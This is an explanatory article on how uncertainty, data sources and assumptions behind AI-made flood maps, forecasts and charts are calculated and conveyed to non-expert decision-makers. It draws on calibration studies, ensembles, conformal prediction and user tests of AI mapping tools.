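# Conveying uncertainty, sources and assumptions in AI-made maps and estimates to non-experts

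## Uncertainty, sources and assumptions in a map or model

Every map and estimate contains some uncertainty. Surveyors make errors, records are incomplete, and cartographers must choose where to draw a line. AI systems now produce flood maps, forecasts and quantitative estimates quickly and cheaply, and many of the people who use them cannot make or check them. Cartography, statistics and psychology all address how to convey the uncertainty, sources and assumptions behind such outputs to these users, as do, more recently, those who train language models. Such a user is a *lay decision-maker*, someone who must act on a map or estimate but lacks the training, data or time to check how it was made. Examples include council members voting on a zoning change and a couple about to buy a house.

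An AI-made map of a valley might show the flood zone in solid blue, with a sharp edge and no notes. A couple whose house stands ten metres outside that edge cannot know whether the edge might be ten metres out. A second map of the same valley might fade the blue from near-certain to unlikely flooding, use hatching to mark the steep slopes where the satellite's radar could not observe the ground, and include a note giving the date of the elevation data and stating that the model does not account for overflowing drains.

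The answer depends on the terrain. *Mapping the Zone* (2009), a National Academies review of US government flood maps, found that the height of a once-in-a-century flood can be estimated to within about one foot at best. A one-foot error in height moves the flood boundary by 8 feet in the mountains of North Carolina and by 40 feet (about 12 metres) on the coastal plain. The house would therefore be well outside the uncertain strip in the mountains but inside it on the coast, and a line alone would look the same in both places. The review noted that a map showing only a boundary implies that every building outside it is safe.

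In 2019, a dam holding mining waste failed at the Brumadinho mine in Brazil. *A probabilistic analysis of the Brumadinho tailings dam-breach using uncertainty quantification* (2026) combined 5,000 predictions of the flow and mapped how often each spot was covered. The mine's offices and the narrow valley below were covered in 90 to 100% of the predictions. Probabilities were intermediate further downstream, and a map of a single scenario would have left out some of those areas. According to *Probabilistic Downscaling for Flood Hazard Models* (2025), probabilities let people weigh their degree of safety, whereas a plain outline only shows safe or unsafe. An outline also hides the reason for a mistake, because a flood/no-flood map looks the same whether the algorithm made a small error or the sensor could not detect the flooding (*Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation*, 2026).

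### Value, location and time

Error and uncertainty are different. Kinkeldey and Senaratne (2018), in *Representing Uncertainty*, give the example of a satellite-positioning receiver that measures elevation. If the true height is known, the error is a single number, such as 10 metres. Otherwise, one can only give a range in which the deviation probably lies, such as plus or minus 10 metres. Map users nearly always have to rely on such a range because they don't know the true value.

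Geographers classify a map's uncertainty by whether it concerns the mapped value (the water will be 40 centimetres deep, give or take 20), location (the boundary may be 12 metres further on), or time (the census behind the population layer is six years old). According to *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026), uncertainty in the value gets most of the attention because it is most directly relevant to maps for the public and for policy.

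In practice the three are linked, because outdated data can put a feature in the wrong place and so give it the wrong height. At one stream, the National Academies found that two elevation sources differed by 21 feet, partly because newer aerial photographs placed the stream in a different position from the older elevation data.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Sampling error* arises when somebody examines only some of the cases. A cook who tastes one spoonful of an unstirred soup may get the salty part. Engineers face the same problem when they estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. The one-foot limit comes from a study of this problem.

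A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy has *measurement error*. Weighing yourself again doesn't correct it, which is why a larger sample reduces sampling error but not measurement error. Around three North Carolina streams, elevations in the national dataset differed from those in an airborne laser survey by about 12 feet.

*Model error* comes from simplifications in the model itself. Dividing distance by the speed limit underestimates driving time, however exact the distance, because it leaves out traffic lights. A flood model that uses a rule of thumb for a city's storm drains can have the same kind of error.

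The remaining kind of uncertainty is *ignorance*, where people cannot give a sensible range for something because they have not thought of it. For example, a buyer may have no idea that the farmer uphill will pave the field next spring, or a modeller may have no record of a blocked culvert.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives a slightly different list, which puts limited knowledge of the underlying processes under one heading and adds disagreement among experts. Disagreement belongs there because it is often the first visible sign of model error. In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) compared two flood simulations of Los Angeles County, both physical models rather than AI. One came from the First Street Foundation, whose property-level data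 US home buyers and lenders use. The other was their own local model, which included street drains. The two agreed on only 24% of the area at risk, and their estimates of exposed people and property in individual municipalities differed by a factor of 4 to 18. Someone who saw only one of the maps would not have known about this disagreement. The comparison alone can't show which model is more accurate, though the local one had much better drainage data.

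### Prediction intervals, coverage and calibration

Numbers can express some of this uncertainty. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Suppose a model predicts the water depth at 100 houses, with a 90% interval for each, such as 0.2 to 0.8 metres. After the flood, surveyors measure the real depths and find that 72 of the 100 lie inside their intervals. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value, here 72%. The intervals were too narrow. Residents who trusted them would have expected about 10 houses to fall outside, but 28 did. High coverage alone doesn't make intervals useful, since a range from 0 to 20 metres would contain the true depth at every house but be too wide to help residents.

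*Calibration* is the equivalent property for probabilities. A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it gives 50 streets a 20% chance of flooding, about 10 should flood. If 25 do, its "20%" has meant about 50% in practice. Nobody can check either property from a single forecast, which is usually all a non-expert decision-maker has.

A precise number can still be poorly calibrated. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) observes that flood-susceptibility maps made by machine learning typically give one figure per pixel, such as 0.73, which looks exact and hides the uncertainty. Its remedy is a statistical method that produces intervals guaranteed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. That guarantee is an average over places like those used to set the intervals, so the misses may still be concentrated on one riverside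 street. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (2026) similarly notes that when most pixels are dry land, a good average calibration score can hide serious local mistakes.

The probabilities on a map can also be unreliable. The AI forecaster in *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) generates 20 varied runs. The probability at each spot is the fraction of runs that put it under more than 15 centimetres of water. The runs resemble each other more than their errors justify, so the band between "certain" and "impossible" on the resulting map is mostly a few cells wide. According to the paper, the values should not be read as real flood frequencies. A resident who saw only the shading would think the map represented uncertainty carefully.

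### What an error bar leaves out

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, when and how they were collected, and what was done to them afterwards. An *assumption* is something a modeller takes as true without establishing it, and on which the model's result depends. An analyst calculates an error bar by varying some inputs and measuring how much the result changes, so anything held fixed adds nothing to the bar's width. The error bar therefore doesn't reflect problems caused by gaps in provenance or unstated assumptions.

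In the version of the First Street data that Schubert and colleagues examined, for example, a later step deletes simulated flooding on land that a dam protects if the dam's design standard covers the event. The map therefore assumes that dams perform as designed. According to an earlier paper on the national model, the modellers estimated the capacity of urban drains from the degree of urbanisation, which they inferred from how brightly an area shines at night. The available documentation does not describe which regional data sources were used for which part of the country, leaving a provenance gap. Running the model a thousand times with varied rainfall would produce an interval but would not fix any of these three problems.

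Official maps also leave out some risks. *Underprediction of Urban Flood Risks* explains that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency directs its mappers to cover flooding from rivers and the sea but not from rain that overwhelms street gutters. An uncertainty interval around a river level therefore doesn't include the risk that a family in the middle of Los Angeles faces from overwhelmed gutters.

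Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish *direct* uncertainty, which is about the number and can be expressed as a range, from *indirect* uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the number and usually has to be described in words. In their example of a migration survey, the confidence interval covers sampling error but not unrepresentative samples or inaccurate answers, which may matter more. The intervals in the surface-water study are limited in the same way, since they account for which flood events happened to be in the sample but not for mistakes by the people who labelled the images.

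### Two ways an AI makes a map

A general-purpose AI system can produce a map by generating a picture from patterns it learnt from other pictures, or by writing code that loads real data and calls mapping software, known as a geographic information system (GIS). The flood forecaster above handles an earlier step, computing the depths that something else must then draw.

AI-generated map images can get the geography itself wrong. Sobczak and Gołębiowska (2026), in *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps*, scored 704 maps from eight popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The maps did best on titles, style and layout, and worst on the mapped data, place names and borders, which carry the information. One reason they offer is that the tools have no direct connection to reliable geographic data. The Map Room's *Gatekeepers, Luddites, Haters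 and AI-Generated Maps* (2026) describes a map of the United States with two Ohios, which a commission of professional cartographers had shared, and a map of Belgium with two Namurs and a south coast.

Anyone who knows the United States will notice if an AI-made map shows Ohio twice. A misplaced border is harder to spot for people who don't know the region, as warmapper notes in *How to spot AI maps*. Surface clues such as misspelled words are also disappearing. In Meow Apps' *AI image model comparison* (2026), a software developer's informal, ongoing test, only one model still misspelled words by December 2026. *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025) reports that experienced cartographers struggled to pick out synthetic map tiles in the style of Switzerland's national maps, although participants also found wrong shapes and broken connections in the generated maps. The tools have improved when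 the user supplies the geography. OpenBible.info's *Revisiting Bible "Vibe Cartography"* describes an older image model that invented rivers and a newer one that restyled a real base map and kept everything in place. But a base map does not help the model place features the map lacks, such as a flood zone.

When an AI draws a map with code, the coastline is usually right because it comes from a data file. Mistakes are more likely to be in the analysis, where they are harder to see. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) lists typical ones: straight-line distance used in place of travel distance, negative travel times, and buffers measured in degrees. The length of a degree on the ground varies with location and direction, so a program can run without an error and still draw a 0.01-degree zone around a school in Boston that reaches about 1.1 kilometres north and south but only about 0.8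 east and west.

On 7,079 tasks with real data from Greater Boston, the two main models the researchers tested produced spatially correct results 47.6% and 57.7% of the time. When the researchers stated the geographic rules in the prompt, checked each program against them and sent violations back for repair, the figures rose to 77.5% and 81.5%. A result counted as correct if the program ran and broke none of the rules being checked, so part of the gain is in passing those particular checks.

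*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, comparing the output file with a known correct answer on 349 tasks drawn from questions that working analysts had asked online. The best of six models solved 32.7% of the tasks in runs from July 2026, though newer models have since done better. Fewer than 3% of that model's calls to the mapping software returned an error message. Most failures came from errors in the plan, such as a missing step or the right steps in the wrong order, and many outputs were close to the correct answer. These near misses are a problem for lay readers because they look reasonable.

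### What an audit would take

Code can at least be inspected, but an auditor needs the input data, the program, the skill to recognise a wrong step and the time to check every step. Pothuri and colleagues had three GIS specialists check their own answer key, which an AI model had drafted. The specialists traced the solutions by hand, step by step, and looked at the intermediate results. The solutions averaged about 12 operations, and the longest had 43. The specialists found faults that automatic checks had missed, including a slope calculated from elevation data with coordinates still in degrees.

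Even a perfect trace of the code does not test the assumptions behind it. Schubert and colleagues exposed the assumptions in the Los Angeles data by building a second model from detailed local records of drains and levees and comparing the results across nearly 1.8 million parcels of land. A generated picture is harder to audit because it has no chain of operations to follow. An auditor can only compare it with a trustworthy map, and someone who had that map would have little need for the picture.

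A home buyer will do none of this. Daniel Huffman, a cartographer quoted in the Map Room, expects some lay readers to take faulty AI maps "at face value". They depend on what the system, or whoever publishes its output, discloses unasked. The problem is older than AI. Under a headline that began "No maps, no insurance", AP (2026) reported that John Solum's family bought a cabin on Black Lake in Michigan after hearing that it was not in a flood zone. Their belongings ended up ruined on the lawn this spring. A buyer can't tell from the phrase "not in a flood zone" whether somebody has studied the shoreline and found it safe or nobody has mapped it.

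## How the uncertainty of a map or estimate is calculated

Modellers usually estimate the probability of a flood by running their model many times, varying the rainfall, the river levels or the model's settings within the range that the measurements allow. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*, and its spread indicates how uncertain the result is. The probability at any spot is the share of runs that exceed a threshold there. Weather services do the same with temperature. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) used the Met Office's software, which computes the share of forecasts above each of 41 temperatures between −10°C and 30°C.

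### Two sites for a clinic

In an invented example, a council is comparing two sites for a clinic, and an engineer has produced 20 flood runs covering the building's planned life. Site A floods in 3 of the 20 runs and site B in 7, so their flood probabilities are 15% and 35%. The single most likely map shows both sites dry, because each stays dry in most runs. Councillors who saw only that map would have no reason to prefer A or to pay for protection at either site.

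Raising the clinic's floor costs 50,000 and would prevent a loss of 250,000 if the flood came. Without the raised floor, the expected loss is the probability times 250,000. That is 37,500 at site A, less than the cost of the floor, and 87,500 at site B, which is more. Raising the floor therefore pays at B and not at A. The general rule is that protection pays when the probability exceeds its cost divided by the loss it prevents, here 50,000 / 250,000 = 0.2. (The rule counts only average money. A council that could not afford to lose the clinic might reasonably act at a lower probability.)

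Suppose somebody checks the model's record and finds that places given a 15% probability have flooded 25% of the time. The expected loss at site A becomes 62,500, so raising the floor pays there too, even though the map looks the same.

Twenty runs are also rather few. Even if every run is realistic, 3 floods in 20 runs are compatible with a true share of about 3% to 38%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 floods in 200 runs, the range would shrink to about 10% to 21%. But more runs would not correct the calibration error, because 200 runs of the same model would still give 15% where the true share is 25%.

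Good calibration isn't enough either. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues note that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always issuing the long-run average frequency. If a quarter of all sites in the district flood, an estimate of 25% for both clinic sites would be calibrated, but it would hide that B is the worse site.

### Ensembles from AI weather models

Weather forecasting has the best evidence on whether AI ensembles are calibrated, because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put an AI ensemble called AIFS ENS into daily use on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts at a time and runs alongside the older physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). One forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor (ECMWF, *Machine Learning Process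 for AIFS ENS*), so larger ensembles have become practical.

The forecasts differ because fifty of them start from slightly altered estimates of the current weather and because the neural network adds random noise during its calculation. The network has to be trained to turn this noise into a realistic spread of forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes how the network makes two forecasts at a time during training and receives a joint penalty, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The penalty grows with the forecasts' average distance from the weather that occurred and shrinks with their distance from each other. Two identical wrong forecasts therefore receive a larger penalty than two different ones that fall on either side of what happened. The CRPS is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities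 they believe.

Google DeepMind has used two designs to generate multiple forecasts. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a possible state of the weather. Starting with different noise gives a different forecast. Its successor FGN, released as WeatherNext 2, varies its forecasts by making small, learned changes to the model itself. Alet, Price and colleagues trained FGN directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025).

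A common check on the result is the spread-skill ratio. It divides the typical distance of the forecasts from their own average by the typical error of that average. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) notes that a ratio below one is usually taken to mean that the ensemble is too narrow, but that a systematic bias can also shift the ratio.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of land temperature for 2022, up to five days ahead. ECMWF's physics ensemble had a spread-skill ratio of only 0.65 to 0.7 at short range, while both Google models were close to calibrated. The paper also looked at record heat, meaning temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

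| Ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast (three days ahead) | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | about 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF physics ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Same, after statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |

The value of 1.48 means that records happened about one and a half times as often as the probabilities implied, which is the same problem as in the clinic example, but in real data. Forecasters routinely correct for this. The correction here uses two earlier years of forecasts and outcomes to fit a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the ensemble's average and spread. It improved the forecasts overall but overcorrected for records, which then happened less often than forecast.

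These results depend on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5, another widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The AI models' advantage on records largely disappeared when the forecasts were checked against ERA5. It returned when they were checked against 5,778 weather stations, but about half of all records at those stations were hotter than every one of the AI forecasts. A station measures one point, while the forecasts describe grid cells a quarter of a degree wide, so they are likely to be less well calibrated for a single street than for a grid cell.

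Results from other tests are mixed. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near one for its own ensemble and mostly too much spread for GenCast. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a regional diffusion model called HRRRCast had too little spread for many weather variables, and a version trained on the CRPS came much closer to the right amount. The evidence supports trusting particular models for particular variables, and it is now good for temperature. It doesn't apply to the AI flood forecaster described earlier, whose 20 runs were too similar.

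### Testing on places left out of the training data

A map of soil carbon or house prices isn't checked daily, so its makers usually set aside some of their measurements, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the measurements they set aside. In *cross-validation*, they repeat this with a different portion set aside each time, until every measurement has been used for testing.

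Held-out points are usually chosen at random, which can make a map's model look more accurate than it is. Field crews tend to collect many samples close together, and samples taken 50 metres apart are often nearly the same. A randomly chosen test point will then closely resemble a point in the training data, so the model can predict it well without having learnt anything that applies 50 kilometres away, where most of the map is. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a global map of soil worms whose model explained 46% of the variation with random testing and 19% with spatial testing. For a map of leaf area, the shares were 62% and 30%.

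Spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks of territory, so that the test points lie far from the training points. This can overstate the map's error if the samples are spread evenly over the whole area, because no place on the map is then far from a sample. For this reason, some statisticians have argued against spatial cross-validation altogether.

Linnenbrink and colleagues propose testing a model on predictions that resemble those it must make for the map. Their preferred method measures how far the places on the map lie from the nearest sample, then divides the data so that held-out points lie about as far from the remaining ones. They tried it on a simulated map of forest biomass in the Amazon, where they knew the true value everywhere. The method estimated the error well for evenly spread, patchy and clustered samples. When the model had to predict a region with no samples at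 all, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. Only a random sample of the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate, and collecting one requires someone to visit and measure the randomly chosen places.

### The area of applicability

An average error is a poor guide to a map's accuracy in places unlike any in the training data. The map of soil worms, for example, covered central Africa and north-east Asia without samples from either. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) developed a method for marking such places, called the *area of applicability*.

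The method compares environments, so a place can be near a sample on the ground and still count as unfamiliar. It first puts the model's inputs, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model. For every place on the map, it finds the training sample with the most similar inputs and measures the difference. It divides this difference by the average difference between training samples to get a dissimilarity index. In the paper's illustration, the nearest sample is 2.46 units away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. This means the place differs from its closest match slightly more than training samples differ from each other on average.

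In the last step, Meyer and Pebesma set a cut-off. They computed the same index for each training sample, ignoring other samples in its cross-validation group, and chose the value that 95% of the samples fall below. Places above the cut-off are outside the area of applicability. According to the documentation of the mapping software *waywiser* (2023), the version of the paper published in 2021 uses a different cut-off, so the border may differ between two maps made with the same method.

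In one simulation with 50 samples across Europe and values between 0 and 1, cross-validation gave a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, in unfamiliar places such as the Alps and the west coast of Norway. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Many mapmakers measure uncertainty by how much the trees' predictions differ, but in this simulation those differences did not match the pattern of the true errors. All the trees were trained on the same 50 samples, so in an unfamiliar environment their predictions could be similar and still be wrong.

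The simulation was a favourable case because the mapped value depended strongly on the model's inputs. The index also doesn't account for anything that isn't an input. If a flood model had no data on storm drains, the index would rate two streets with the same slope and rainfall as equally familiar, even if only one had drains.

### Conformal prediction

Held-out errors can also give a prediction interval directly, through a method called conformal prediction. A modeller trains the model on one part of the data, uses it to predict the other part, and sorts the errors there by size, ignoring their sign. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, give the standard formula. With *m* held-out errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the interval is

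prediction ± the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* = (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up.

With 99 held-out errors and a 90% target, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 metres and the model predicts 0.5 metres of water at a house, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 metres.

Together with the 99 held-out errors, the error at the new house makes 100. If nothing sets the new house apart from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true depth lies inside the interval. This is true however the model works and however good it is, though a poor model will get wide intervals. The formula needs at least nine held-out errors to give a finite 90% interval.

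The width of the cone on US hurricane maps is based on past forecast errors. When a language model writes a range without a calculation like this, no one knows how often such ranges contain the true value.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for maps. It holds only on average, as with the flood-susceptibility intervals described earlier. The basic method also gives every house an interval of the same width, so the intervals may be too wide on the plain and too narrow in the gorge even when the guarantee holds on average.

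The other limit is that the method assumes nothing sets the new house apart, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose that all 99 errors come from a flat farming district and the new house stands in a steep valley. Its error will probably rank near the top, and the 90% no longer follows. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns of the same problem for any input outside the range of the held-out data. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026), which predicts how much water the snowpack holds, uses the same kind of intervals and acknowledges that its data may be only approximately exchangeable.

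### Intervals for a new region

One remedy is to give more weight to errors measured near the new place. *GeoConformal Prediction* (Lou, Luo and Meng, 2024) did this for house prices, and its intervals contained 93.67% of the true prices. Intervals from bootstrapping, which refits the model many times to resampled data, contained at most 81%. But weighting by distance only works where somebody has measured errors nearby. In one of Sen and Saha's simulations, where all the held-out points were in a distant patch, a method of this type returned an infinitely wide interval for a quarter of the places.

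Later work divides the world into regions. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) applied a localised method to satellite images from five regions to identify which of 62 types of land use each image showed. The method gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. The sets contained the right answer 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%, but coverage was lower in Asia and Europe. A typical set contained seven land uses, which may accurately reflect the uncertainty but leaves a planner with many possibilities to consider.

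Sen and Saha's method predicts each error from the errors around it. If a model has underestimated pollution at the surrounding monitors, it has probably underestimated it at the new site too. The method subtracts the predicted error and builds the interval from the error that remains. It also widens the interval where there are few monitors.

The method was tested on fine-particle pollution at 723 monitors across the United States. When monitors were held out at random, its 90% intervals contained 89.8% of the true values and were 18% narrower than those of the basic method. When one state was held out at a time, average coverage fell to 88%, compared with 87% for two earlier spatial methods.

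That average hides large differences between states. For the 19 regions with enough monitors, Sen and Saha used half of the local monitors to predict the intervals' coverage at the other half. In the six regions with the lowest predicted coverage, they expected 77% and found 74%. In the seven with the highest, coverage was 98%, so the intervals there were wider than necessary. The check worked well, but it requires measurements from the new region, and reweighting data from elsewhere has not yet replaced them.

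### Geospatial foundation models

Many new maps start from a *geospatial foundation model*, a network trained on huge numbers of satellite images that others then adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 of these models in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*. None of the 63 that outsiders could use came with a documented way to quantify uncertainty. The researchers also asked a small group of ecologists and conservation scientists what would make them trust an AI output. Of the ten who answered, five chose a clear picture of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, and three chose high benchmark scores.

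Whoever builds the final map must therefore add the uncertainty. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) trained extra models to predict a low and a high value for the number of fungal species in the soil. The resulting intervals were meant to cover 90% of held-out samples but covered 85.4%, and they were 118 species wide on average. Wider intervals tended to mark poorer predictions, so they were useful despite the shortfall. *Reducing the Uncertainty in Determining the Origin of Natural Commodities* (2026) combined chemical measurements with features from Google's AlphaEarth model to work out where a product was grown. Regions from a conventional Bayesian calculation should have contained the true origin 95% of the time, but did so only 82 to 91% of the time. Conformal regions came very close to their target, as long as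 the true origin was on the list of candidate places.

Calibration can also get much worse when image quality drops. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models, half of them geospatial, by training a simple classifier on top of each. On clear images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 3 or 4 percentage points. The study then added artificial cloud at five levels. At the middle level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the gap exceeded 20 points for all but one model. Nearly all the models were overconfident, and the geospatial models were more so than those trained on everyday photographs. A possible reason is that the geospatial models' internal description of an image changed less when cloud covered it, so the classifier's confidence stayed high, though the evidence for this is correlational.

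The standard fixes did not help much. Rescaling the confidence with a constant fitted on clear images failed under cloud, as did averaging five classifiers that all used the same underlying model's output. Another type of classifier roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Users could not filter out the bad predictions by discarding the least confident ones, because many wrong predictions had high confidence. The clouds were synthetic, and a careful agency would screen out heavily clouded images beforehand. Still, a confidence layer checked only on clear images deserves little trust after a storm, when people most need a flood map.

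### Mistakes that every run shares

An ensemble, like any error bar, leaves out uncertainty about whatever its makers held fixed. If all 20 of the clinic's flood runs assume that the culvert under the road stays clear, the runs may agree closely and all be wrong. Held-out data help only if the culvert was blocked during a past flood and somebody measured the water. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, because the errors it uses also come from past data.

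ECMWF faced a shared problem of this kind in 2026, when it was about to upgrade the physics-based system that provides starting conditions for AIFS ENS. In tests, the AI ensemble's forecasts got worse when they started from the new version's data. Running more forecasts would not have solved the problem, since all of them would have started from the same unfamiliar data. ECMWF therefore retrained the AI model and switched both systems to their new versions on 12 May.

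Combining different models helps more, as long as they make different mistakes. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that the Met Office's regional ensemble improved when they blended it with either ECMWF's AI ensemble or its physics ensemble. Blending the two ECMWF ensembles with each other worked less well because their errors were too similar. The AI ensemble had learnt partly from the physics system's own analyses. Agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than it seems, and disagreement can be more informative, as with the two flood models of Los Angeles.

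The simplest way to handle an assumption that someone doubts is to change it and run the model again. Suppose the engineer repeats the 20 runs with the culvert blocked, and site A now floods in 12 of them. The estimated probability of flooding at A is then 15% if the culvert is clear and 60% if it is blocked. If the chance of a blockage is above about 11%, the overall probability of flooding exceeds 20% and raising the floor is worth the cost. The runs can't be used to estimate the chance of a blockage, but the road crew that clears the culvert may have a fair idea of it.

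## Where AI tools lose or invent uncertainty

Suppose the engineer's report puts the chance of flooding at clinic site A at "roughly 15%, or much higher with a blocked culvert". Before the councillors vote, a clerk may ask one AI tool to turn that estimate into a chart, another to redraw the flood map and a third to summarise the report in half a page. Any of these tools can drop the qualifications, even if the engineer calculated them properly. Councillors without an engineer's report may ask a language model for an estimate, and the range it gives may not come from any calculation.

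### Charts drawn from text

Text-to-chart tools extract numbers from a passage and plot them. Zhang, Aurelia and Tang (2026), in *UncertaintyVis*, looked at what happens to the words around those numbers. One of their source texts described a research centre of "nearly 70,000 square meters". A conventional tool extracts 70,000, drops "nearly" and draws an ordinary flat-topped bar.

The researchers found 211 expressions of this kind in 12 news articles, reports and academic papers and sorted them into four categories. They built a tool that draws each category differently. Many expressions belong to more than one category, so the counts below add up to 384.

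| Category | Example | Count | How the tool draws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential derivation (the reader has to work the value out) | 10,000 students, of whom 6,000 study engineering | 161 | Hatched bar for the other 4,000, with a question mark that opens the calculation |
| Surface form normalisation (one value in several formats) | "2.5M" and "2,500,000" | 112 | Thicker border; a click shows the original wording |
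| Precision boundaries (approximations, ranges, "more than") | "approximately 15%" | 79 | Wavy top edge, bracketed bar or fading colour |
| Non-inferable gaps (no number to plot) | "significant improvement" | 32 | "N/A" in place of the bar |

Only the last two categories are about uncertainty in the usual sense. Subtracting 6,000 from 10,000 gives an exact answer, and writing a number in another format doesn't make it less certain.

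Twelve people aged 23 to 30, all with degrees, learnt the symbols and then took a matching test with four options per question. They picked the right description for a chart 85% of the time and the right chart for a description 76% of the time. For the two line charts, they scored 67% and 100% when choosing the description, but only 50% and 42% when choosing the chart. (The paper's 53% average for choosing line charts includes a question that its table lists as a bar chart.) The low scores matter because forecasts over time usually appear as lines.

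Most participants understood the wavy edge immediately. Eight of the 12 were confused by the fading colour, and all 12 disliked "N/A", which some took for zero or an error. When they read whole documents, they answered 83% of questions correctly with the charts and 75% with plain text, but with only 12 participants that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also marked the phrases by hand before a language model processed them, so the test provides little evidence about whether a tool could find them by itself.

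The repair can itself introduce false precision. The tool extends a bar by 3% for "slightly higher", 5% for "higher" and 8% for "much higher". The designers chose those percentages, and an author who wrote "more than 15%" may have meant 16% or 30%. The tool also labels the research centre's area "~70,000", so readers can't tell that the true area is below 70,000.

Tests of chart-making tools rarely check how the tools handle uncertainty. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer 25 questions with charts of official Dutch statistics. They scored the charts on 22 yes-or-no items, such as whether the axis labels were clear and the filters correct, but none of the items concerned uncertainty. A search program ranked the data tables for each question, and the system always used the top-ranked one. This was the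 right table only 36% of the time, although most of the wrong tables it chose contained similar data.

A later version let the model inspect and revise its own charts. The best set-up, which used a now-old model, scored above 9 out of 10 on visual design, code and data. It could also send ambiguous requests to a human for help, but it never did. The scoring gave no credit for telling the reader that the table was only an approximate match.

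Research on maps has a similar gap. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) notes that existing tests of mapping agents mostly compare text and neglect the accuracy of the symbols on the finished map. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) classifies 48 papers along six dimensions, including task, display type and evaluation method. Uncertainty isn't one of them, though individual systems may still handle it.

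### A hazard map that AI agents draft, score and revise

More than 1,700 Japanese municipalities produce their own hazard maps, often without a trained cartographer. In *Agentic Hazard Mapper*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several AI agents do the cartographer's work. One agent selects and filters the data, another chooses colours and symbols, and another arranges the legend and explanations. Standard mapping software then draws the map from their instructions.

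An evaluation agent scores the finished image. A revision agent passes each criticism to the agent that can fix it; for example, criticism about clutter goes to the agent that filters the data. The system then draws a new map. From the second round on, the evaluator compares the new map with the previous one and adds the estimated change to the old score, because an AI model's absolute scores tend to vary from one evaluation to the next. The loop ends when the score is high enough or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds, and the system keeps the best-scoring map.

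This depends on whether an AI model can judge a map from its image. In *MapIQ* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2025), models from 2024 scored 41 to 45% on average across three map types, compared with 92 to 93% for human experts. The hazard mapper uses much newer models, and the four map experts who reviewed its work found that the evaluator's feedback generally matched their own judgment.

Wu and colleagues tested the maps on 24 people aged 21 to 31 who had little or no experience of hazard mapping. Each participant used an official map of one district and a generated map of another in the same city. The tasks included finding shelters, identifying the hazards at a given home and planning an evacuation route. Participants scored 0.75 out of 1 with the generated maps and 0.66 with the official ones, and finished in 19.9 minutes rather than 26.5. Twenty preferred the generated maps. Participants'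 ratings of how well they understood the severity of a hazard were mostly good for both types of map and did not differ significantly.

These are real gains for people planning an evacuation, but accuracy here means reading the map correctly. A participant who reads the official flood boundary correctly gets full marks even if the true boundary lies ten metres beyond it.

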